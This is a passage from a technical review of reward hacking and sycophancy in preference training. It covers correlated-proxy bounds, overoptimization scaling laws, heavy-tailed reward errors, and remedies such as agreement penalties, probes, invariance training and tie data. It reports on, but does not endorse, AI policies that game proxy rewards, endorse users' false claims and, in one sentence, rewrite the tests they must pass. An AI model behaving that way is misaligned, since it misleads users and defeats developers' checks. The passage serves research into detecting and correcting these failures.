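Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and find the one under which the new policy does worst. In the same units, the result is

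T ≥ ρP − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²).

This is the exact worst case, so no guarantee based on the same three numbers can be stronger. They train policies to maximize it and report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieves in several test environments. Designers still have to supply a value for ρ, which they can't measure without some access to the true reward.

### Amplified sycophancy without reward hacking

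Consider again the reward that scores only agreement, which at β = 1 raised the rate of agreement from 70% to 87% on true claims and from 30% to 55% on false ones. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so that the base policy earns 0.7 on average whether users are right or wrong. What optimization does to overall accuracy depends on how often they are right:

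| Share of claims that are true | Correlation ρ | Accuracy at β = 1 | Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on it | Accuracy if the policy always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 78.5% | 75.8% | 80% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 65% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 55% |
| 50% | 0 | 66.0% | none | 50% |

(The figures use the reward minus its average for each prompt, because the arbitrary constant per prompt would otherwise distort the correlation.)

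When 80% of users' claims are true, this is not reward hacking at any optimization strength, because even a policy that always agrees is right more often than the base policy. The policy still becomes much more sycophantic. When 65% are true, the same reward raises accuracy at β = 1 but lowers it below 70% once β passes about 1.9. When 55% are true, accuracy falls below 70% once β passes about 0.5. So the same reward can be harmless on average for one population of users and hacked for another.

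Liu and colleagues' bound equals the actual accuracy in every row, so the example is a worst case for its correlation. The reward raises agreement by 25 points on false claims and 17 on true ones, because agreement with false claims had more room to rise from the base policy's level.

In the last row, accuracy falls by four points, but this doesn't count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The correlation is zero, so the reward was never a proxy in their sense. On false-stance prompts alone, the correlation is −1. Their definition therefore can't apply to the prompts that define sycophancy here unless those prompts are mixed with others on which agreement is right.

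Whether this counts as reward hacking also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose endorsing a false claim is three times as harmful as rejecting a true one. When 80% of claims are true, the policy at β = 1 gains 13.5 correct answers per 100 on true claims and loses 5 on false ones. Those 5 now count as 15, so the net result is a loss. The correlation is still positive, so this would be reward hacking, even though the policy and users are the same as in the first row.

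### Misread labels, biased labelers and errors at the top

Laidlaw and colleagues identify reward hacking only by its outcome, while other authors consider its cause. A reward can come to favor false agreement for at least three reasons.

The reward model may misidentify why labelers preferred an answer, as in the worked example, where they preferred correct answers but the model attributed the preference to agreement. The invariance test would expose this error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) classes such errors under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper uses the term "causal Goodhart" for this type, in which a confounder links a feature such as length to quality. It also counts overoptimization of a reward model as a special case of reward hacking.

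The reward may instead match the preferences of labelers who favor agreement. Authors disagree about how to classify this case. Shapira and colleagues would call a unit test or proof checker that rewards wrong answers a specification failure, but they would not use that term for a reward learned from preferences that reflects the labelers' biases. They mention overoptimization and hacking separately, as complications that could alter the effects they predict.

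In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues count sycophancy as reward hacking. They define the true objective as what developers want, so a labeler's preference for agreement is already a flaw in the proxy. Sycophancy belongs mainly to the lowest of their four levels, "feature-level exploitation", in which a policy exaggerates traits that correlate with high scores but don't cause success. The higher levels are faked reasoning, manipulation of the judge and, at the top, tampering with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that a program has to pass. They add that sycophancy can go deeper than stock phrases of agreement, as when a model builds an argument around the user's belief and leaves out the counterevidence.

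Gao and colleagues take a position in between. They describe a mismatch between labels and what people intend as an additional source of overoptimization, but note that their experiments can't capture it.

The disagreement is mostly about what the true reward is. A policy that flatters labelers has succeeded if their preferences define the true reward, but if the true reward is truthfulness, those preferences were already a flawed proxy before anyone trained a reward model on them. The survey's usage fits the ordinary meaning of reward hacking better, since developers presumably don't want chatbots to endorse falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues' distinction is more useful for diagnosis, because a more accurate reward model would fix only the sycophancy that comes from misreading the labels.

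Finally, the reward may be right on average but wrong among its highest scores, as in the earlier example where stronger optimization reversed the effect of weaker optimization. The technical literature on reward hacking is mainly about errors of this kind, and most of it doesn't mention agreement with the user.

### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the ground truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, then optimized policies against the proxies.

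The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward began to fall later when optimizing against them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

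According to the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak were at N = 100, best-of-N would do worse than the base policy only when N exceeded about five million. Best-of-N may therefore pass its peak early and still hardly ever produce reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

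Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to "extremal Goodhart", meaning that optimization moves the policy to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer track quality. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each additional point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall.

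The covariance formula for the effect of increasing β also applies to the true reward. If the true and proxy rewards are positively correlated within prompts under the base policy, weak optimization must raise the true reward. The true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reaches zero, and beyond that point responses with higher proxy reward tend to be worse. The theory allows this reversal but doesn't predict it. Gao and colleagues showed that it happens with real networks and follows a regular curve.

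The gold reward stands in for the labelers, so their setup can detect only departures from it. If the gold model favored agreement, a policy that became more sycophantic would appear to improve.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as the true reward. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Agreement is also a fairly simple feature, so it might behave similarly, but the experiments concerned length.

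### Recent theory on best-of-N and the KL penalty

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define hacking as starting when the true reward peaks and more optimization begins to lower it, even if the policy is still better than the base policy. They derive the same zero-covariance condition for the peak in a softened version of best-of-N, which usually but not always picks the top-scoring draw.

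In the worked example, whether hacking occurs depends on the definition. With 80% true claims, overall accuracy peaks at 80.5% when β is about 2.3, then falls toward 80%. Hacking begins at that peak if any decline counts, but never occurs if accuracy has to fall below the base policy's 70%. Neither definition captures the change in sycophancy. At the peak, the policy endorses 82.5% of false claims.

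Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-N and under exponential reweighting. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. One counterexample has four responses with proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the proportions 1, e^(−2), e^(−8) and e^(−18). Under exponential reweighting, the average true reward is 0.12 for the base policy, 0.79 at β = 4, 0.21 at β = 8 and 0.88 at β = 12, so it has at least two turning points. The theorem holds if the true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is probably the common case. But a developer who sees the average true reward start to rise or fall can't be certain that the trend will last.

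In their experiments, small proxy reward models learned from the choices of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels reversed. Optimizing against some proxies produced the familiar pattern in which the true reward rises and then falls. Optimizing against others lowered the true reward from the start, so the base policy was best.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N provably falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 · ε · √N, where ε measures the reward model's error. In these cases, drawing four times as many responses doubles the minimum shortfall.

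More preference data should allow more optimization, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the training data contain M comparisons and the policy may diverge from the base policy by at most K, the true reward can rise by no more than

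s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful divergence by only about 2.3.

They tested the effect of the amount of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, under both best-of-N and exponential reweighting. That formula explained 95% to 99% of the variance. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

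This result has little bearing on agreement. Rewards in the model are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas a reward model learns about agreement from every mixed pair. The labels also come from the gold model, so adding labels always adds information about the truth, which isn't the case when labelers are biased.

### When the error has a heavy tail

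The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base policy, while their true reward stays at the base policy's level.

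Suppose the chance that a base response scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy copies the base policy except in one reply out of 200, which scores above 1,000. This raises the average reward by about 5 or more, at a divergence of only 0.07. Making these replies rarer and more extreme can achieve the same gain with even less divergence. If one reply in 200,000 scores above a million, the average gain is at least as large and the divergence is about 0.00014. If those extreme scores are errors, the true reward has hardly changed. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, a gain of 5 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 12.5.

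The amplification formulas don't cover this case because they depend on the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses, which is infinite for every positive β when the reward has a heavy tail. No exact optimum exists then, and the weak-optimization formula is unreliable however small β is.

Real reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found score distributions that looked light-tailed, though the results for random text were somewhat ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its replies would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa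 and colleagues doubt that training would usually reach one.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, they prove that true quality instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit. This result can fail when the error isn't independent of quality, even if it averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, but has a large random error for middling ones. Selecting for extreme scores then picks out middling responses with lucky errors, and average quality never gets far above one standard deviation.

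Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, so they suspect that such dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. A bias toward agreement is a clear example of dependent error. If noise has the same light-tailed distribution for agreeing responses and corrections, it multiplies the average exponential weight of both groups by the same factor. That factor cancels out of the odds formula, so the noise can't make a policy more sycophantic. But in the worked example, the error on false claims always favors the agreeing response.

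## Corrections to the reward, the reward model and the data

Developers can try to cancel an error that always favors the agreeing response because, unlike random noise, it has a known direction. They can adjust the reward during optimization, train the reward model differently, or change the comparisons it learns from. Adjusting the reward can work whatever caused the bias, but only if developers can recognize the unwanted behavior. Whether the other two remedies work mostly depends on what caused the bias.

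### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues set the modest goal that training shouldn't make the policy agree with a false stance more often than the base policy does. The base policy meets this goal, but keeping it would lose everything else the policy learns from RLHF. They therefore look for the policy that meets the goal with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum, π_β.

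Three things determine a policy on a given prompt: its rate of agreement q, the relative probabilities of its agreeing responses, and the relative probabilities of its corrections. Its divergence from π_β has a part for each:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = D(q, q_β) + q · KL(among agreeing responses) + (1 − q) · KL(among corrections).

Here q_β is the rate of agreement under π_β, and D is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with rates q and q_β. The goal restricts only q, so the best policy has the same relative probabilities within each group as π_β, which makes the last two terms zero. D grows as q moves away from q_β, so if q_β is above the base rate, the best permitted value of q is the base rate. Otherwise π_β already meets the goal and needs no change.

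Optimization multiplied the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the mean of exp(βr) among the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ the mean among its corrections. A constant penalty on agreeing responses undoes this. The corrected reward is

r(y) − λ · A(y), with λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or with λ = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Ordinary RLHF with this reward on false-stance prompts leads to exactly the policy that Shapira and colleagues want, and they prove that it is unique.

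In the worked example, the reward is 1.05 higher for every agreeing response than for every correction, so λ is 1.05 at any β. At β = 1, the penalty lowers sycophancy from 55% back to 30%.

With more varied rewards, the penalty λ depends on β. In the earlier case, every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives a penalty of 0 at β = 0.1, 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 1.76 at β = 1. A developer who set the penalty for β = 0.5 but trained at β = 1 would still see sycophancy rise from 30% to 60%.

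Even the right penalty restores only the rate of agreement, not the mix of agreeing responses. In the same case at β = 1, about 94% of the agreeing responses would be high-scoring, compared with 10% under the base policy. If those high-scoring responses are unusually persuasive arguments for a false claim, users would see them about nine times as often as under the base policy.

### What the penalty requires

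The penalty applies only where the user's stance is false, so the developer has to know which stances are false. Suppose again that 80% of claims are true and that the base policy is right 70% of the time on true and false claims alike. At β = 1, a penalty limited to false claims raises overall accuracy from 78.5% to 83.5%, because the policy keeps its gain on true claims. If the penalty applies to every prompt, agreement with true claims also falls from 87% to 70%, and overall accuracy drops to the base policy's 70%. A developer who could identify false claims this reliably might do better to reward correct answers directly, which could push sycophancy below the base rate.

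Training also needs a detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe of a network's internal activations. They warn that responses often endorse a stance only through selective framing, and that optimization may exploit a detector's systematic errors. Even random errors can be harmful under strong optimization. If the detector misses a tenth of agreeing responses and wrongly flags a tenth of corrections, sycophancy in the worked example ends at 35% for β = 1 and 78% for β = 4. The agreeing responses it misses keep their full reward, so stronger optimization makes them more common.

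Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with one λ for all false-stance prompts, which keeps the average rate of agreement at its base level but not the rate on each prompt. Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time on two equally common prompts, and the reward for agreeing is 2 points higher than for not agreeing on the first prompt and the same on the second. At β = 1, the shared penalty is about 1.2. Agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

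Both versions leave the base policy's sycophancy in place. Even before preference training, OLMo 3 almost always switched to a wrong answer that the user named, and a model that still did so after training would satisfy the constraint.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty or measured whether the smallest correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. To support penalizing agreement, they cite an earlier experiment that subtracted a similar signal from the reward.

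### A penalty from inside the reward model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the reward model's internal activations, to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. The method assumes that the reward model represents sycophancy internally, even if it gives sycophantic responses high scores. This is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues had found that a preference model selected more truthful responses when the conversation opened with a request for the truth.

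Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on four labeled datasets, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open-ended ones. The new reward is R − λS, where R is the ordinary reward and S is the probe's score. They chose λ so that, across 32 responses to the same request, the standard deviation of λS was three-quarters that of R. If R and S were independent, λS would account for about 36% of the variance of the new reward.

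They tested this with best-of-N, for N up to 32, on requests for feedback on 300 poems. The user either expressed no opinion, said "I really like the poem", or expressed dislike. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's comments were more positive than when the user expressed no opinion. They measured sycophancy by how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As N increased, this difference grew with the ordinary reward from UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, but shrank with the new reward.

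This shows that a probe can reverse the direction of amplification for one behavior, chosen because best-of-N was known to increase it. Comments on a poem can't be checked for truth, so the result doesn't concern agreement with false claims. The paper also doesn't measure whether the comments became less useful in other ways, and it leaves the tradeoff between control and performance to future research.

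It is also uncertain what the probe detects. As evidence that it tracks sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman show its scores for each word of a response about whether to stick to one's values. The phrases it scores as least sycophantic include "authenticity" and "integrity", but a probe that only detected words about honesty would give the same result.

Unlike the theoretical penalty, the method applies to every prompt, whether or not the user is right, and gives a bonus to responses that the probe scores as the opposite of sycophantic. With a large λ, this could reward needless criticism.

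### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

A single penalty on agreement can't distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one that changes its answer because of good evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned reward with several terms that treat these cases differently. A policy should give the same answer whether or not someone with authority asserts an opinion, but different answers when the evidence in the prompt differs.

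Their training data are 800 groups, split equally among mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has a question, an opinion, and two passages of evidence, one for the opinion and one against it. The model first answers from each passage without any pressure. These two answers are the baselines, and the researchers discard any group whose baselines don't clearly contradict each other. They then add pressure, always in favor of the original opinion. In a group about universal basic income, for example, the person asserting the opinion is a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

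A small classifier estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, and the reward combines its outputs:

- Pressure resistance is high if the response doesn't contradict the baseline for the same passage.
- Context fidelity is high if that baseline implies the response.
- Position consistency applies only when the passage opposes the opinion. It rewards responses that the baseline implies and penalizes those it contradicts.
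- An agreement penalty applies to noncommittal language and to responses that imply the asserted opinion.

A fifth term, factual correctness, covers mathematics and physics. Its formula is the same as the one for context fidelity, so it only gives that term more weight in those subjects. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user's opinion, which creates the same problem as penalizing agreement on every prompt. The other terms have to outweigh the penalty whenever the user is right.

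Early in training, the policy drifted toward very short, evasive replies that all scored about the same. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so this left it nothing to learn from. The researchers fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on the unpressured baselines, using a stronger KL penalty (β = 5 in the notation here), and giving no reward to responses under 60 words.

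After training, five models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user, even though the training data contained no such cases. The rate fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points for each model, including a drop from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the remedies discussed here, this one had the largest measured effect on sycophancy in the narrow sense, though the models still adopted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Some of the reported rates, such as 78.1%, aren't possible with the stated 200 questions, so they may be averages over several runs.

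Other results were smaller or mixed. Before training, the models gave in at most 6% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?", so there was little room for improvement. On a test of social sycophancy, emotional validation and indirect language fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models accepted the user's framing and sided with the user on moral questions no less often. The reward therefore changed the tone of advice more than it changed whether the models challenged a premise, and failing to challenge a premise is closer to sycophancy as defined here.

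Mohsin and colleagues don't report a test of general quality. Their definition also counts any bare claim of authority as pressure that should have no effect, although a real expert's opinion is some evidence. In other work, reducing sycophancy made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, and a reward for ignoring authority might have the same side effect.

### Training the reward model to ignore a feature

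Developers can try to train the reward model so that agreement doesn't affect its rewards, instead of correcting the rewards afterward. Wang and colleagues, whose invariance condition appeared earlier, add a term to the reward model's training loss. They group responses by the spurious feature, for example into those with and without the phrase "Yes, you are right." The added term uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the distribution of rewards differs between the groups. This statistic compares the groups' averages for many functions of the reward and takes the largest difference. Training then balances predicting labelers' choices against giving both groups similar rewards.

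The unconditional version of the correction compares all responses with the phrase to all responses without it. The conditional version makes this comparison separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. In the planted-phrase experiment, the conditional version lowered the share of prompts on which every sampled response had the phrase from 92.67% to 19.78%, as reported earlier. The unconditional version lowered it only to 62.64%.

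The worked example suggests why the conditional version does better. A reward that depended only on correctness would average 1.32 more for agreeing responses than for corrections, because users are usually right. The unconditional version would penalize this reward even though it is a good one. Comparing chosen responses only with chosen ones, and rejected only with rejected, shrinks the difference to about 0.62. The difference would disappear if labelers never made mistakes.

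The experiment's design favored the conditional version because the researchers planted the phrase at random. Within the chosen responses, the phrase was unrelated to quality, so a perfect reward would have passed the conditional test exactly. Real agreement would be harder to separate from correctness. The experiment also included no false claims.

The added term can reduce quality. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative after planting correlations with irrelevant topics. On film reviews, the conditional version reduced average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional version raised it to about 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to well over 90%. The better version depends on the data, so a developer might not know which to use.

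This method also requires a label for the spurious feature on every response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* proposes a related invariance method meant to handle several shortcuts together, including long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the features. Their factored reward model splits the network's internal summary of a response into two lists of numbers and calculates the reward from the first list only. During training, the first list has to predict labelers' choices, but a penalty limits how much information it can hold. The two lists together have to contain enough information to reconstruct the original summary. A separate predictor is trained to predict labelers' choices from the second list, and the network is trained to make those predictions fail.

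In the paper's own planted-phrase test, the factored reward model lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while the ordinary one lost 11.4. The factored model was also more accurate on unaltered data, picking the preferred response 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model. A judge preferred the chatbot trained on the factored reward in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward in 12.1%, with ties in the rest.

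Despite these results, it isn't clear that the method would remove a preference for agreement, because nothing in the training objective marks agreement as irrelevant. Two of the four pressures push anything that predicts labelers' choices into the first list, and agreement predicts those choices in the worked example. Only the limit on information could keep agreement out, and only if the first list already contained better evidence of correctness.

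The limit on information seems to provide most of the protection. A reward model with that limit but without the split lost 4.0 points in the same test. However, training a policy on mathematics with this model lowered accuracy on the main test sets from 66.9% to 48.0%, while training with the factored reward raised it from 66.9% to 74.0%. Resistance to a planted phrase therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward will remain reliable under optimization.

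### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues train reward models on the ties described earlier, which are pairs of equally good responses with a randomly chosen winner. If such ties could be made for agreement, training the reward model in the worked example on about one tie for every two comparisons would lower its weight on agreement from 1.05 to about 0.67. Five ties per comparison would still leave the weight at about 0.16, so suppressing the feature can take a lot of extra training data.

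The follow-up method, selective tie learning, lessens this drawback. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary comparisons. They then edit preferred responses to change the spurious features but not the quality, and treat each original and its edited copy as a candidate tie. They keep the candidates whose two responses the model scores most differently. Finally, they train a new model, from the same starting point as the first, on both the comparisons and the selected ties.

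They tested this on two artificial tasks, reversing the spurious correlations after training. One was a hotel choice similar to that in their earlier study. In the other, the model had to prefer the safer of two responses, and the safer one usually contained more emojis in the training data. For hotels, 500 ties selected by score difference gave an accuracy of 92.1%, against 74.6% for 500 random ties. For emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The rule based on each tie's predicted effect, which takes more computation, did about as well as selection by score difference on hotels and worse on emojis.

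Neither task involves sycophancy, and the method needs an edit that changes only the spurious feature. Deleting emojis is easy, but such an edit is rarely possible for agreement on a factual question. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data. A comment under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* also points out that ties can't improve a model beyond the best measure of quality available for making them. If the people who make the ties share a user's misconception, they may treat a false response and a true one as equally good.

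*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses ties more aggressively, to stop a model from learning writing style when it is supposed to learn facts. In each tie, it labels the response with the unwanted style as the loser, and it weights these pairs so that the style is no more common among winners than among losers. In the worked example, labeling the more agreeable response as the loser in the same way would reduce the learned weight on agreement from 1.05 to zero with only about one tie for every two comparisons.

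This can overshoot if the reward model uses more information than the developer assumes. With a second feature for correctness, the ordinary data already produce a weight of zero on agreement. According to the approximate equations, adding the one-sided ties would push that weight to about −0.86, and the reward would then penalize agreement itself. Ties with random labels would leave the weight at zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* acknowledges that its balancing doesn't remove effects that arise because style and facts are correlated, and relies on limiting training to keep them small.

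### Changing the comparisons

A reward model would be less likely to learn to favor agreement if the user's stance didn't predict which response is correct. One way to achieve this is to copy each labeled comparison, reverse the user's suggestion in the copy, and keep the label. For example, if labelers preferred the reply that muscle can't become fat, the training data would include that preference once with a user who suggests it can and once with a user who suggests it can't. The preferred reply would then agree with the user exactly half the time, so even a reward model that can't check facts would give agreement no weight.

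This would also remove the effect of labelers' preference for agreement itself, because a label that favors the agreeing reply in one copy would favor the disagreeing reply in the other. It wouldn't correct labels that favor a false answer. Replies that mention the user's opinion would need rewriting, since "you're right" makes no sense under the opposite hint.

None of the studies discussed here tests this on a reward model, but an earlier team tried something similar with ordinary fine-tuning. According to Papadatos and Freedman, the team trained four models on correct answers that didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on survey questions about language technology, the subject of the training data. It didn't fall on questions about philosophy or politics.

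A developer could also audit the data and reweight it, using validity judgments like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues to give false claims more weight. In the worked example, counting every pair about a false claim four times gives true and false claims equal total weight. Agreement then wins half of the weighted comparisons, and its learned weight is zero. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 64% of the actual number of pairs.

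Reweighting this way relies on labelers choosing well when the user is wrong. Suppose that when the user's claim is false, labelers prefer the agreeing response 58% of the time, as in the closest available comparison in HH-RLHF, and that when the claim is true, they prefer it 90% of the time. Giving both kinds of claims equal weight would lower the agreeing response's overall win rate from 84% to 74%, but the reward model would still learn to favor agreement. Giving false claims more weight would only make it learn the labelers' bias on those claims more thoroughly. The developer would have to remove or relabel the bad choices, and nobody has measured how doing so affects a trained model's sycophancy.

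Shapira and colleagues expect independent labelers to help with bias that comes from labelers defending their own beliefs, but this remains a conjecture. Independent labeling would also be hard to apply to feedback buttons, where the user who wrote the prompt is the only judge, and users may know better than strangers whether an answer met their needs. Replacing people with AI judges avoids the labeler's self-interest, though the judge's instructions can reintroduce a preference for agreement.

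When the labels depend on which model wrote each response, as with half of OLMo 3's preference data, better labelers can't help. The developer could choose models that give in to users equally often to write the responses, so that giving in doesn't help predict the label. This might not be enough, because the two Qwen3 models gave in at similar rates, yet the students differed greatly depending on which of the two wrote the chosen responses. With only the OLMo 3 pairs that a judge had compared directly, the increase was smaller but still occurred.

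### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies make different assumptions about why the reward favors agreement, and most of them remain untested on agreement with false claims:

| Remedy | Cause it assumes | What the developer has to supply | Evidence on agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal penalty | None in particular | A detector of agreement and a way to identify false stances | None |
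| Linear-probe penalty | None in particular | Examples of sycophancy and access to the reward model's activations | None; it reduced flattery about poems |
| Separate rewards for pressure and evidence | A single score that confuses the two | Opposing passages of evidence and a classifier | Wrong suggestions succeeded about 16–17 points less often |
| Causal regularization | A feature that shouldn't affect the reward | A label for the feature on every response | None; tested on a planted phrase |
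| Factored representations | A feature that adds little to better evidence of quality | No list of features | None; tested on a planted phrase |
| Selective ties | A feature that doesn't affect quality | An edit that changes only that feature | None |
| Reversed hints | A learned link between the user's stance and the label | Prompts and replies that make sense under both hints | None for reward models |
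| Reweighting by validity | Users who are usually right | Judgments of users' claims | None |
| Independent labelers | Labelers who defend their own beliefs | Labelers who didn't write the prompts | None |
| Writers of similar sycophancy | Labels that reveal which model wrote a response | Each writer's rate of sycophancy | Indirect, from comparisons of writer pairs |

The two main causes, a shortcut and a real preference among labelers, need different corrections. A more accurate reward model fixes only the shortcut. Factored representations also fix only the shortcut, because a feature that labelers truly reward is a legitimate predictor of their choices. Causal regularization, ties and reversed hints can address both causes, because the developer decides that agreement shouldn't count and overrides the labelers.

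A developer could find out which cause dominates by reversing the user's hint on prompts where the reward favors the false answer. If the preference reverses too, the reward depends on the user's stance, and training it to ignore that stance should help. If the reward still favors the same false answer, labelers or the reward model probably share the misconception. The developer would then need labels from people who know the subject or can look up the answer. The five crowdworkers who judged each misconception in Sharma and colleagues' study could not look it up.
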